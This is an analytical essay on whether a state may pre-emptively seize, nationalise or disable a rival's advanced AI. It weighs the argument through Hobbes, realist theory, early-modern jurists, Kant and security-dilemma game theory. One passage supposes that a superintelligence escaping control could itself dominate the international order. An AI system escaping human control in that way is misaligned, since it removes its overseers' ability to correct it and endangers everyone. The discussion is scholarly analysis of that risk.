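# Pre-emptive Seizure of Advanced AI by a State: The Arguments and Their Limits

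## What it means to seize AI capability first

A state pre-emptively seizes advanced AI when it takes control of the most capable AI systems, or the means to build them, before a rival does. The proposed justification is that the rival would otherwise dominate it. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most strategically important work. Superintelligence is the more extreme case, in which AI is far beyond human ability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above field mice.

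Suppose the government of state A believes that state B is a year from superintelligence. A's own programme is perhaps a year behind B's. B has made no threat and moved no troops, and its leaders say they want the technology for medicine and growth. They may well mean it. But A's ministers think that once B has the system, A's survival will depend on B's goodwill, and no later government of A will be able to change that. What may A's government do in the year before that happens?

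Officials in Washington were working on related questions by late 2026. On 4 October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) On 5 November the Justice Department announced a unit to protect American AI from foreign states, among others, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Later that month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A government in A's position would have to decide how much weight to give such statements, which are forecasts rather than measurements. None of the official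 steps amounts to seizure. The AI companies remain private, and six of them agreed with the White House on 3 December to hire outside auditors and form internal teams to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### What there is to take

AI capability has physical and informational parts, and a state can do different things to each. Chips are the specialised processors that train and run AI models. Data centres are the buildings that house thousands of chips and supply them with power and cooling. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Know-how covers the methods of training models and making chips. Some of it is in documents, but much of it is only in the heads of the staff.

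| Part | Can a rival take it? | Can a rival copy it? | Can a rival destroy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, if it can reach them | Only with fabrication plants of its own | Yes |
| Data centres | Only by holding the ground they stand on | Slowly, by building its own | Yes, or it can cut the power and cooling |
| Model weights | Only if it also deletes every other copy | Yes, and perhaps unnoticed | Only by reaching every backup |
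| Know-how | No | In part, by spying and hiring | Hardly |
| Staff | It can recruit or detain them | No, though it can train its own | It can kill them or frighten them off |

B cannot use chips that A has impounded, but it keeps its model if A's hackers copy the weights. The theft may end B's lead, but it can't give A a monopoly. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

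Stolen weights also need chips to run on. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at a hundred times human speed, with 10,000 copies working around the clock. Each copy needs computing power, so a thief with a tenth of B's chips could run only about a thousand copies, and B would probably keep pulling ahead. A state that wants B's position, not just a look at B's work, therefore has to get hold of hardware too, and that hardware is in buildings on some country's territory.

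Destroying a rival's AI capability is easier than seizing it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground can take three to five times as long as an ordinary build, at a total cost in the hundreds of billions, and insiders and hackers could still interfere with the training run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions how long it would take to produce AI chips domestically, build a data centre or reach a given level of model capability. Without those estimates, A's ministers can't tell whether a strike would delay a rival by five months or five years.

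### Four acts under one phrase

"Seizing AI first" can refer to at least four actions by A, and an argument that justifies one often does not justify the others.

A could build superintelligence before B and then keep a monopoly on it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues treat that recommendation as the offensive version of what they call the monopoly strategy. They reject it because they expect rivals to attack the project before it finishes. A needs no special justification for building something faster than a neighbour, but it does need one for keeping the monopoly. It would have to stop B, and then every other state, from building superintelligence for as long as the monopoly was to last. Self-defence doesn't justify this,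 because most of those states would never have threatened anyone. A would need some other reason why they should accept its monopoly when A refuses to accept one held by B.

A could instead take over the AI companies inside its own borders, up to nationalising them. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) urges nationalisation, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes it. A would be using its power on its own citizens and shareholders, so B has no obvious complaint. The justification has to come from A's constitution and politics: whether the state has the authority, what it owes the owners, and whether officials would run the work more safely than the firms do. Fear of B can be part of that case, but taking over a company in A does not by itself slow down a data centre in B.

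A could also seize assets abroad. It could impound chips in transit, steal weights, detain researchers, or, at the extreme, occupy the land where factories make the chips. Many of these assets would belong to third parties. Hendrycks and colleagues describe Taiwan as central to AI chip production, and a state that occupied Taiwanese plants to keep B from superintelligence would be attacking people who might have no superintelligence project at all. A would have to show both that B is dangerous and why others should be harmed to make A safe.

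A could also disable or delay B's AI capability without acquiring it, which is called denial. Hendrycks and colleagues build a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on the threat of denial. Denial isn't strictly seizure, which means taking control of AI capability or gaining and keeping a monopoly on it. Yet of all A's options, denial best addresses what A's ministers fear, a superintelligent system in B's hands, because it removes or postpones that system without giving A new power over anyone. This holds only if A stops there. If A wrecks B's project and continues its own, the strike was the first step towards a monopoly, and A needs the much stronger justification that a monopoly requires.

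### Pre-emption and prevention

Pre-emption means acting against an attack one believes is imminent, while prevention means acting against a danger that is not imminent but that one expects to grow. The political scientist Jack Levy also separates them by motive. A pre-emptor wants the advantage of moving first, while a preventer wants to stop an unfavourable shift in relative power. Pre-emptors, Levy writes, "do not want war but feel that they have no choice", whereas preventers want a war now to avoid a worse one later. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War*, Scott Silverstone more bluntly describes prevention as "simply about fear of the future".

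Under Levy's test, an air strike on B's data centres in month three would be preventive, and so would a raid to capture B's chips, because A's motive is the coming shift in power and B is not about to attack. A's ministers expect only that B will finish building its system in twelve months. B's leaders would still have to turn that capability into weapons or some other means of coercion, and decide to use it against A. Building faster than B, or taking over firms at home, is neither pre-emption nor prevention in this sense, since it involves no force against B. A strike would be pre-emptive if A learned that B had the system running and was about to use it to disable A's nuclear forces, but hardly anyone who talks about pre-empting a rival's AI means that situation.

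Even careful work sometimes confuses prevention with pre-emption. Hendrycks and colleagues call sabotage and attacks on data centres "preventive action" in one passage, and in another describe a national superintelligence project as vulnerable to "preemptive attack", though the attack would be of the same kind. The confusion matters because pre-emption has a much better reputation. Many people who would never defend a war against a growing neighbour will defend a state that shoots first at an army already on its way, and calling an attack "pre-emptive" appeals to that sympathy.

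A defender of A could reply that imminence matters only because it shows that waiting is no longer an option. With AI, A's last chance to act usefully may come long before any attack, perhaps before B's final training run ends. A would then face the same necessity that excuses the pre-emptor, only earlier. This reply has some force, but a last chance to act is not evidence that an attack is coming. When A's ministers look at satellite pictures of B's construction sites, they learn nothing about intent, unlike someone who sees a gun raised.

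### What the first holder would have

A's ministers fear that B will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state or coalition could resist its holder. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, an online forum of the effective altruism movement, defines this advantage in terms of complete world domination and adds two cautions. The advantage depends on the situation, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, since the holder might have to be safe from every existing and future attack. A state does not have a decisive strategic advantage if it can devastate its rivals but cannot stop them from devastating it in return, as has been the case for nuclear powers for decades.

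Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck another country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn deterrence itself, for example through AI that could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stopped any retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly clearly meets the definition. A state whose rival had subnuclear dominance would be in serious trouble, but it could still make its own conquest ruinous, so "we must act or perish" would overstate its position.

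How long the advantage would last matters as much as its size. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects claims from people who expect a decisive advantage and think that, past some point, the leader could hold its lead indefinitely. Others doubt a decisive advantage would arise at all. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

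### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the full argument for seizure runs as follows.

1. Rival: a rival state will soon have the capability.
2. Dominance: the first state to hold it can rule the rest.
3. Distrust: no promise that the rival made would bind it once it held that power.
4. Success: seizure would work, at a cost that the seizing state can bear.
5. Permission: a state may do this in order to survive.

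Therefore the threatened state may seize the capability first.

The claim that a rival is close to building advanced AI is part forecast and part intelligence estimate, and both parts are shaky. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that estimated a 50 per cent chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that many people now expect this within a decade. Believing that a particular country is twelve months away requires far better evidence than either forecast. They also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of what a system can do are often wrong. They judge that China, the rival most people have in mind, does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

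Dominance combines a factual claim about technology with a strategic claim about how everyone else would respond. It also assumes that the first holder stays in control of what it has built. Rendall and colleagues think that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself end up at the top of the international order. A system that B loses control of would threaten A too, so this danger gives A one more reason to want B's project stopped. But it gives A no reason to finish its own system, or to capture B's half-built one and switch it on, so it favours denial over seizure.

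The distrust premise is a strategic claim, more about incentives than character. B's leaders can be sincere today, but that doesn't settle what they will choose in two years. The premise says that *no* promise would be enough, so one adequate assurance would refute it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks for such assurances and suggests that adversaries might not need confidence that restraint would last forever, only that it would last until the strategic situation changed.

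Success is also a strategic claim, and whether it is true depends on which act A has in mind. A could succeed in copying B's model weights but leave B's project intact, or it could occupy a chip factory that might be destroyed in the process. Every version requires A to know where B's capability is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that frontier AI projects are probably quite visible as long as training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change.

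Permission is a moral claim. No discovery about chips or training runs could establish it.

The argument needs all of its premises to be true, so it is less certain than its least certain premise. Suppose, for illustration, that A's analysts give Rival, Dominance and Distrust 80 per cent each and treat them as independent. The chance that A ends up at B's mercy is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If seizure has an 80 per cent chance of averting that outcome, it lowers the chance by about 41 percentage points. Write L for the loss that A would suffer under B's rule and C for the expected harm from the attempt, including any war that follows. Seizure beats doing nothing when 0.41 × L is greater than C. A defender of seizure can concede a great deal of doubt about the premises and still get this result if L is large enough, and permanently losing independence is an enormous loss.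 But an attempt that risks nuclear war makes C enormous as well. A also usually has alternatives besides doing nothing, such as bargaining, protecting its own forces or trying to catch up.

A can use that sum to judge only whether seizure is rational, meaning whether it serves A's interests given what A believes. Whether seizure is right is a separate question, because the sum leaves out everyone except A, including the engineers in B's data centres, the third country whose factories A occupies, and the people who would live under A's monopoly afterwards. Whether it is lawful is also a separate question. A's legislature might lawfully take over every AI company at home and gain nothing against B. A covert operation that corrupted B's training run might save A and physically harm nobody, but still break the law.

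Writers on the subject often conflate these questions, and the easiest mistake is to infer that seizure is right because it is rational. A theory can explain why a frightened state strikes first without excusing the strike. Claims about permission are usually ambiguous too, because "a state may do this to survive" can mean that morality allows it or that international law does, and an argument for one reading is not an argument for the other.

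## The classical argument from fear and conquest

A's ministers reason much as the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes did in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes asked how people would live without a government, and concluded that even peaceable people would have good reason to conquer their neighbours.

### Why a moderate person conquers

Hobbes begins by claiming that people are roughly equal in ability. They differ in strength and wit, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. This equality makes people about equally hopeful of getting what they want. When two of them want something they can't both have, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other.

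Competition breeds distrust, which Hobbes calls "diffidence". Anyone who has planted a field and built a house on it has to expect others to band together and take his crop, and perhaps his life or liberty too. He therefore has reason to be afraid before any particular neighbour has done anything to him. Those who drive him out will then face the same danger from someone else.

In this situation, Hobbes writes, there is "no way for any man to secure himself so reasonable as anticipation", by which he means mastering other people, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to endanger you. Mastering a dangerous neighbour goes further than striking first to kill him, because it also lets you use his strength against the next threat. Hobbes's anticipation is therefore closer to seizure than to denial.

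Hobbes argues that people who only want to be left alone can't rely on defence, because some others enjoy conquest and carry it further than their own safety requires. Suppose ten landholders of equal strength share a valley, and one of them likes conquering. If each defeated neighbour's strength adds to his own, he is twice as strong as anyone else after his first victory and three times as strong after his second. A landholder who stays behind his wall gets no stronger, so sooner or later an attacker will be strong enough to get past it. Hobbes concludes that people who would otherwise be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds" have to grow as well.

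The moderate landholder doesn't have to know that the valley contains a conqueror. If he gives each of his nine neighbours an independent 10 per cent chance of being one, the chance that at least one of them is a conqueror is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent. Each neighbour can make the same calculation, counting him among the possible conquerors.

Hobbes concludes that because a man needs to enlarge his dominion over others to survive, "it ought to be allowed him". Where no common power exists, he thinks, there is no law, so nothing anyone does is unjust. Everyone has a right to everything, including other people's bodies. If A may seize B's data centres on this ground, B may act first and seize A's. A minister in A who cites Hobbes to justify a raid therefore can't call a raid by B unjust.

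The weakest step is the claim that nothing else would be as reasonable as mastering everyone. Hobbes has already said that weak people can combine against a strong one, so the moderates in the valley could presumably form a league. His answer is that words are easily broken, and that promises hold only when people fear the consequences of breaking them. But in chapter 14 he makes it the first law of nature to seek peace as far as one has any hope of getting it, and adds that a man should give up his right to everything when others are willing to do the same. He may use "all helps and advantages of war" only when he cannot obtain peace. A's ministers have decided that no promise from B would be good enough, but unless they first looked for terms that B would be afraid to break, they have skipped a step that Hobbes requires.

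### From persons to states

Hobbes expected readers to doubt that people had ever lived like this, so he gave kings as an example. Because sovereigns are independent, they stand "in the state and posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. He meant the forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers, and their spies in neighbouring countries. War, for him, includes any period when people are known to be willing to fight, just as bad weather includes the days when rain is likely. By that definition A and B are already at war, although neither has moved any troops.

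Yet Hobbes thought war between states was bearable because sovereigns protect their subjects' industry, so people behind a guarded frontier can still farm, trade and study. According to course notes from Pomona College, the Dutch philosopher Spinoza observed that states are harder to surprise than individuals and that nobody can eliminate one at a single blow. A state can therefore risk waiting when an individual could not.

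Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, takes this further. Natural equality makes individuals dangerous to one another, but he suggests that states can build an artificial equality of power that helps to keep them at peace. The forts that Hobbes cites as proof of hostility may also deter attack. Jaede rejects the political theorist Hannah Arendt's reading, on which Hobbesian states must keep expanding merely to preserve themselves, though he does quote Hobbes saying that states enlarge their dominions for their own security on all sorts of pretexts. (Charles Beitz, a later political theorist, objected to the whole comparison, partly because states depend on one another in ways that Hobbes's individuals don't.)

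A defender of seizure has a good reply to this. If B's system could disable all of A's forces at once, A would be nearly as vulnerable as a sleeping man and would lose its reasons to be patient. Superintelligence would return states to the condition that Hobbes thought they had mostly escaped.

That reply depends entirely on the Dominance premise, and Hobbes is hard to cite in its support, since his argument starts from an equality in which nobody is too strong for a group of others to kill. If B gains a decisive strategic advantage, that equality ends. A's ministers could say that they are acting because this is the last year of equality. That may be a good argument, but it depends on a chance to act that will soon be gone, whereas Hobbes's landholders face the same danger every year.

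Hobbes also gives A's ministers less support than they need when they appeal to survival. Jaede stresses that for Hobbes the state is an artefact that people make to protect themselves. Conquest destroys the state but not necessarily its people, who are free to submit to the victor in return for their lives and liberty. Hobbes thought that rulers ought to treat conquered subjects like any others. The right to self-preservation belongs first to A's citizens. If their lives would probably be safe under B, a government that risks nuclear war to keep A independent endangers the people whose safety was supposed to justify the risk.

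Still, Hobbes assumed a victor who needs subjects. According to Jaede, an invader has to establish mutual trust with the defeated to gain sovereignty over them. A ruler whose AI systems did the farming, building and fighting would need little from A's people and might offer them little. Nobody knows whether B would behave that way, but if it did, its rule could be worse than the conquests Hobbes had in mind.

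Hobbes supports the Distrust premise, at least until someone finds terms that carry a penalty for breaking them. He also supports Permission, but he grants it equally to B. For Success, he offers only the general idea that more dominion brings more safety. He gives no support for the claim that a rival is near, and his assumption of equality counts against Dominance.

### Is dominance safe?

According to the Pomona College notes, realists, the international relations theorists who owe most to Hobbes, apply his reasoning to the great powers, the states that could put up a serious fight against the strongest. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the American political scientist John Mearsheimer gives the version closest to the case for seizure. He assumes that no authority stands above states, that every great power has some ability to attack, that none can be certain what the others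 intend, that each wants above all to survive, and that each acts rationally. A state in that position can't tell how much power will be enough in twenty years, so its most reliable protection is to have so much that nobody can challenge it.

Unlike Hobbes's argument, Mearsheimer's doesn't assume that some people enjoy conquest. Every state in his system could be content with what it has and still try to dominate, because none can verify that the others are content. A minister who followed Mearsheimer might believe everything B's leaders say about their aims and still want to stop the project.

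This position is known as offensive realism. Mearsheimer expects frightened states to weigh their likely losses before attacking, and to wait when those losses would be too great. He also thinks that a great power can usually hope to dominate only its own region, because armies have trouble crossing oceans. He allows an exception for a state with clear nuclear superiority, which could destroy its rivals without fearing retaliation. Such superiority is very close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly. If superintelligence could provide one, then under offensive realism A would have a strong reason to obtain it first and to keep B from ever obtaining it.

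An offensive realist therefore accepts Distrust, accepts Dominance if the technology proves it true, and judges Success case by case. The theory is about prudence, so it can't establish Permission.

Defensive realists, among them Kenneth Waltz, start from the same fear but conclude that expansion can leave a state less secure, because it frightens others into arming and joining forces against it. Napoleon's France is a standard example. In the valley, two victories make the conqueror three times as strong as any single neighbour, but the seven remaining landholders are together more than twice as strong as he is. They can stop him if they unite before his fourth victory, which would give him half the valley's strength.

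If A bombs B's data centres or occupies chip factories in a third country, other governments learn that A will use force to stay ahead. They have less reason to unite against B, which has only been building on its own land. A's use of force could easily lead them to form a coalition on B's side.

An offensive realist would answer that coalitions are slow, because each member hopes another will do the fighting, and that a coalition formed after B had gained a decisive strategic advantage would be too late. Armies took years to conquer Europe, which gave other states time to combine. If a lead in AI became unbeatable within months, a coalition might come too late either to stop B or to punish A. The coalition argument is strongest if AI power grows slowly enough for other states to see it and respond.

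The Pomona College notes give two further reasons for doubt. The first comes from the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who points out that realists make conflict sound inevitable and then advise states to keep a balance of power and avoid threatening one another, which he thinks has been good advice for avoiding war. The second is that Canada and the United States live at peace although one is far stronger, so a much weaker neighbour isn't always conquered. A's ministers would say that Canada's position rests on American restraint, and that they refuse to depend on B's. But they need to explain why B would use its advantage against them, since the advantage alone doesn't show that it would.

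Defensive realists can grant Distrust and even admit that B is close. They deny Success for most kinds of seizure, and they doubt Dominance as long as a coalition has time to form.

### Is a neighbour's growth a cause of war?

European jurists argued for two centuries over whether a state may attack a neighbour that has grown strong but has done it no wrong. Alberico Gentili, an Italian lawyer working in Elizabethan England, favoured acting early. Panizza (2005), in *Political Theory and Jurisprudence in Gentili's De Iure Belli*, contrasts Gentili's support for pre-emptive self-defence with the theologians' insistence on necessity. Gentili thought theologians should keep quiet about matters outside their office, and he distrusted attempts to deduce the law of war as if it were geometry. According to Panizza, he worked within general principles but drew largely on practice and historical examples.

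In *De Iure Belli*, published in its full form in 1598, Gentili argues that nobody has to wait to be attacked when it is safer to act first. The fear must be justified, and suspicion alone is not enough. He gives no general rule for when fear is justified, but he thinks that states should oppose powerful and ambitious rulers, who are never satisfied with what they have. He is more useful to A's ministers than any other jurist, since he would not make them wait for B to attack. But he would want to know whether B's leaders were ambitious as well as powerful, and nothing in the opening case shows that they are. Gentili accepts Permission in principle, but only for a state with better evidence than A has.

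The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius rejected the argument from growth in 1625. In his chapter *Defense of Person and Property*, he held that a danger must be immediate before a person may kill to prevent it. The victim need not wait for the blow, because an attacker who seizes a weapon with a clear intention to kill has already given him the right to act. But Grotius did not accept every degree of fear as a justification for killing. Borrowing from the Roman writer Aulus Gellius, he wrote that a gladiator must kill or be killed, but that human life in general is not like that. Hobbes used the same image a quarter of a century later to describe the normal condition of kings.

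Grotius considers a man who learns that someone is plotting to poison him. The man may not kill the plotter, since knowing about the plot may let him prevent it, and he can turn to the law. A's ministers have no court that could order B to stop. *Defense of Person and Property* makes some allowance for this difference by letting a sovereign guard against remote as well as immediate aggression. Suspicion of hostile plans can justify "measures of armed prevention" and indirect hostility, but not starting a war. A could guard its model weights, harden its networks and disperse its forces. Sabotaging B's training run would be much harder to justify as armed prevention, and bombing the data centre could not be justified that way.

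In the chapter *On the Unjust Causes of War*, Grotius holds that to justify war, a state must have reason to fear its neighbour's intentions as well as its power, and the fear must amount to "a moral certainty", meaning practical certainty. His example is a neighbour who builds fortifications that might one day be a threat. Unless a treaty forbids them, the right response is to build fortifications of one's own.

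B's data centres are like those fortresses in that B is building them on its own land and has broken no agreement. They may differ, however, in how much a delay matters. A state can usually respond to a fortress by building its own a year later, but A's ministers fear that superintelligence a year later would be useless. This difference would probably not persuade Grotius, who could accept every other premise and still reject Permission. He admits that attacking a growing power may be expedient but denies that this makes it just. "No full security can be enjoyed" in human life, he writes, and a state must meet uncertain fears with defensive precautions and trust in God.

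Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist and diplomat, looked for a middle position in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He argued that power is a threat only when the will to do harm goes with it, but that the two go together so often that a state needn't wait for proof. Once a growing power has shown itself unjust, greedy or domineering, its neighbours may demand guarantees and, if it refuses, use force. If it has no such record, they should ask for an explanation, accept the answer and take sensible precautions.

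Vattel's procedure applies well to A and B. A would begin by asking B what the system was for. It could form alliances, and it could favour its friends in trade, which Vattel regards as lawful at any time. A modern example would be refusing to sell B advanced chips. If B's conduct then gave A good reason to doubt its sincerity, A could ask for guarantees such as inspections and treat a refusal as evidence of bad intentions.

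With AI, though, a refusal is harder to interpret, because an inspector with access to an AI project might be able to copy the model weights, which isn't a risk when an inspector counts the guns in a fortress. A peaceful government could therefore refuse inspection for the same reason as a hostile one. A would learn little from a refusal unless it had asked for guarantees that an honest B could safely give.

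Vattel also makes the right to act depend on the probability of the danger multiplied by the size of the harm. This is sensible for ordinary disputes, but permanent subjection to B is so large a harm that even a small probability of it could justify a great deal. He adds that a state's foresight can hardly go too far when its safety is at stake. A minister could use that remark to avoid the requirement of ill intent almost completely.

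One of Vattel's own examples shows the danger. Several European powers fought to keep Louis XIV's grandson off the Spanish throne because they feared that France and Spain together would dominate the continent. The grandson kept the throne, and Vattel later judged that the powers had been too suspicious. Those powers had far more evidence of Louis's ambition than A has of B's. Vattel accepts Permission once there are signs of ill intent, but on what A knows, he would tell its ministers to ask questions and find allies.

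### Kant's two answers

Immanuel Kant gave two answers to the question, which seem at first to conflict. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he considers states that have no common law above them. He says that when one such state grows menacingly powerful by acquiring territory, it wrongs a weaker state even before doing anything to it, and the weaker state may lawfully attack. A's ministers could cite this passage in their favor, although B is growing through invention at home and has taken nobody's land.

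Two years earlier, in *Perpetual Peace*, Kant had proposed a test that seems to forbid the same attack. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* quotes him as saying that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is not compatible with their being made public". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. Kant applies the test to smaller states that want to attack a powerful neighbour before it has injured them. If they announced this policy, the neighbour would strike first or divide them, and they would suffer the harm they feared even sooner. The policy is unjust because it works only if kept secret.

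If state A announces that it will attack any state that comes within a year of superintelligence, state B has strong reasons to hide its data centres, hurry its final training run and perhaps attack A first. Other countries with AI programmes have the same reasons. A's programme is only a year or so behind B's, so other states could soon justify attacking A by the same principle.

The two answers are easier to reconcile than they look. Kant says that the publicity test presupposes some lawful relationship between states, at least an agreement to keep the peace. The permission of 1797 applies to the lawless condition, which he thinks states have a duty to leave. If A and B already have treaties that both mostly keep, the publicity test is the better guide, and A may not strike. If they live without any common law, A may have Kant's permission to strike, but he also requires it to help end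 that condition. In either case, he rejects any standing right to attack whichever state is ahead. He can accept that B is close and that nobody can be sure how it will act, and still hold that A's fear doesn't settle what A may do.

A defender of denial could object that some threats work only in public. The deterrence theory of Hendrycks and colleagues depends on such a threat, since B can't be deterred by a threat it has never heard. Kant even adds a second principle, that a maxim which needs publicity to succeed agrees with both right and politics. But a robber also needs his victim to hear the threat, so needing publicity can't be enough to make a threat just. An announcement that A would disable any superintelligence project, and would stop its own on the same terms, has a better claim to be just, because other states could know the whole policy and still have a reason to support it.

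Kant also warns that passing the publicity test doesn't prove a policy just, because a state with decisive superiority doesn't need to hide its plans. If A already had a monopoly on superintelligence, it could announce that it would destroy every rival project, and no one could make it regret the announcement. The test is most useful while B can still respond, which is also the only time A's ministers would consider a strike.

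## The security dilemma

In Mearsheimer's theory, great powers could all be content with what they have and still try to dominate one another. John Herz, a German-born political scientist, had named this predicament half a century earlier in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that groups living side by side under no common authority have to worry about attack, so they gather power to escape the power of others. This makes the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst. The cycle continues because nobody in such a world ever feels entirely safe.

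*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the idea the form most scholars now use, which is that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. A householder who bars his windows threatens nobody except burglars, but the navy that Britain needed before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary complained to the king that a superior German navy would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He was right, but he overlooked how vulnerable Germany's colonies and trade were to the British fleet, which the Germans knew very well.

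Governments are bad at seeing how they look from abroad. Jervis quotes the American secretary of state Dean Acheson, who told a Senate hearing in 1949 that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at aggression. Any nation that felt threatened by it, Acheson said, should remember that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty proved Soviet guilt. A's ministers would make the same mistake if they treated B's complaints about A's AI programme as evidence that B was planning something.

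### Two games that look alike

Suppose A and B must each decide whether to hold back or seize the other's AI capability, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for A and B, with A's number first.

| | B holds back | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A seizes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. If A holds back, it gets 4 when B does the same and nothing when B seizes, so holding back is worth 4p. If A seizes, it gets 3 when B holds back and 1 when B seizes too, so seizing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Holding back is better when 4p is greater than 1 + 2p, which means when p is above one half.

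Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing, so a hunter who doubts his companions chases a rabbit himself. Distrust can therefore lose them the stag even though they all prefer it.

Now raise the gain from seizing alone from 3 to 5.

| | B holds back | B seizes |
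|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A seizes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Seizing is now worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which beats 4p by 1 whatever A believes about B. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states seize and get 1 each, although each would have got 4 if both had held back. Trust doesn't help, because A would seize even if it were certain that B wouldn't.

A trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the gain from seizing alone reaches 4, the value of mutual restraint. Much of the argument over AI races is about whether the gain for states is above or below that value. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, partly because they think a race would endanger both racers.

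A government that wanted only safety could still prefer a monopoly to restraint, which would put it in a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt. If A would rather take B's capability than live beside a B that it knew to be harmless, its motive looks more like ambition than fear. But Jervis points out that leaders can't bind themselves or their successors, so a neighbour that is satisfied now may not be later. A monopoly would protect A if B changed its mind. The case for seizure depends on this argument.

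A state can also argue for seizure less honestly, by leaving out the option of mutual restraint. A 1903 British army memorandum on railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan ranked the outcomes if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone built one, and if both did, and it favoured building. As Jervis notes, it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. A ministry that compares a world where "we" have superintelligence with one where "they" have it likewise leaves out the possibility that neither does.

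### Fear of the other side's fear

In the stag hunt, A's best choice depends on p, which depends partly on what B thinks about A. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players who fully understood their situation could still be driven to attack by their expectations of each other. He was interested in a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of attack grows as each side accounts for the other's fears.

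A simple case with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose everyone in both capitals believes the following about the other government. There is a 10 per cent chance that it will seize no matter what. There is a 15 per cent chance that it is very nervous and will seize if it sees at least a 10 per cent risk of being the victim. There is a 30 per cent chance that it is fairly nervous and will seize at a risk of 25 per cent. Otherwise it is an ordinary government with the stag hunt payoffs and will seize only if the risk is above 50 per cent.

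The 10 per cent risk from hostile governments is enough to make the very nervous governments seize, which raises the risk to 25 per cent. That makes the fairly nervous ones seize, which raises it to 55 per cent. At that level the ordinary governments seize too, so every government does, although most wanted to be left alone. If the chance of a hostile government had been 9 per cent, the very nervous ones would not have seized and the risk would have stayed at 9 per cent.

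Real cabinets don't know these percentages, and few reason through every step. But the example suggests why a small piece of bad news, such as a rumour of a breakthrough in B's laboratories, might have a far larger effect than it warrants as evidence about B. This effect also depends on an advantage to moving first. If the victim of a surprise attack could hit back just as hard afterwards, nervous governments would have no reason to hurry.

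### Attack, defence and AI

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to protect one's own. The combinations of these two factors give four possible worlds.

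| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others can't tell which you are preparing | The worst case. Peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often be secure at the same time |
| Others can tell | Peaceful states can identify one another and get some warning, but aggression may pay | The safest case |

Jervis thought that most of history resembled the top right of the table, and that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. The generals of 1914 believed that whoever moved first could win quickly, but trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. If they had known how strong the defence was, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Even a mistaken belief among governments about the balance between attack and defence can therefore start a war.

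With AI, whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage depends on the target. AI projects are easy targets, since missiles can reach the data centres and thieves can copy the model weights. If two states both depend on data centres they can't protect, each has some reason to hit the other's first. This resembles the early nuclear age, when both sides relied on bombers that an enemy could destroy on the ground.

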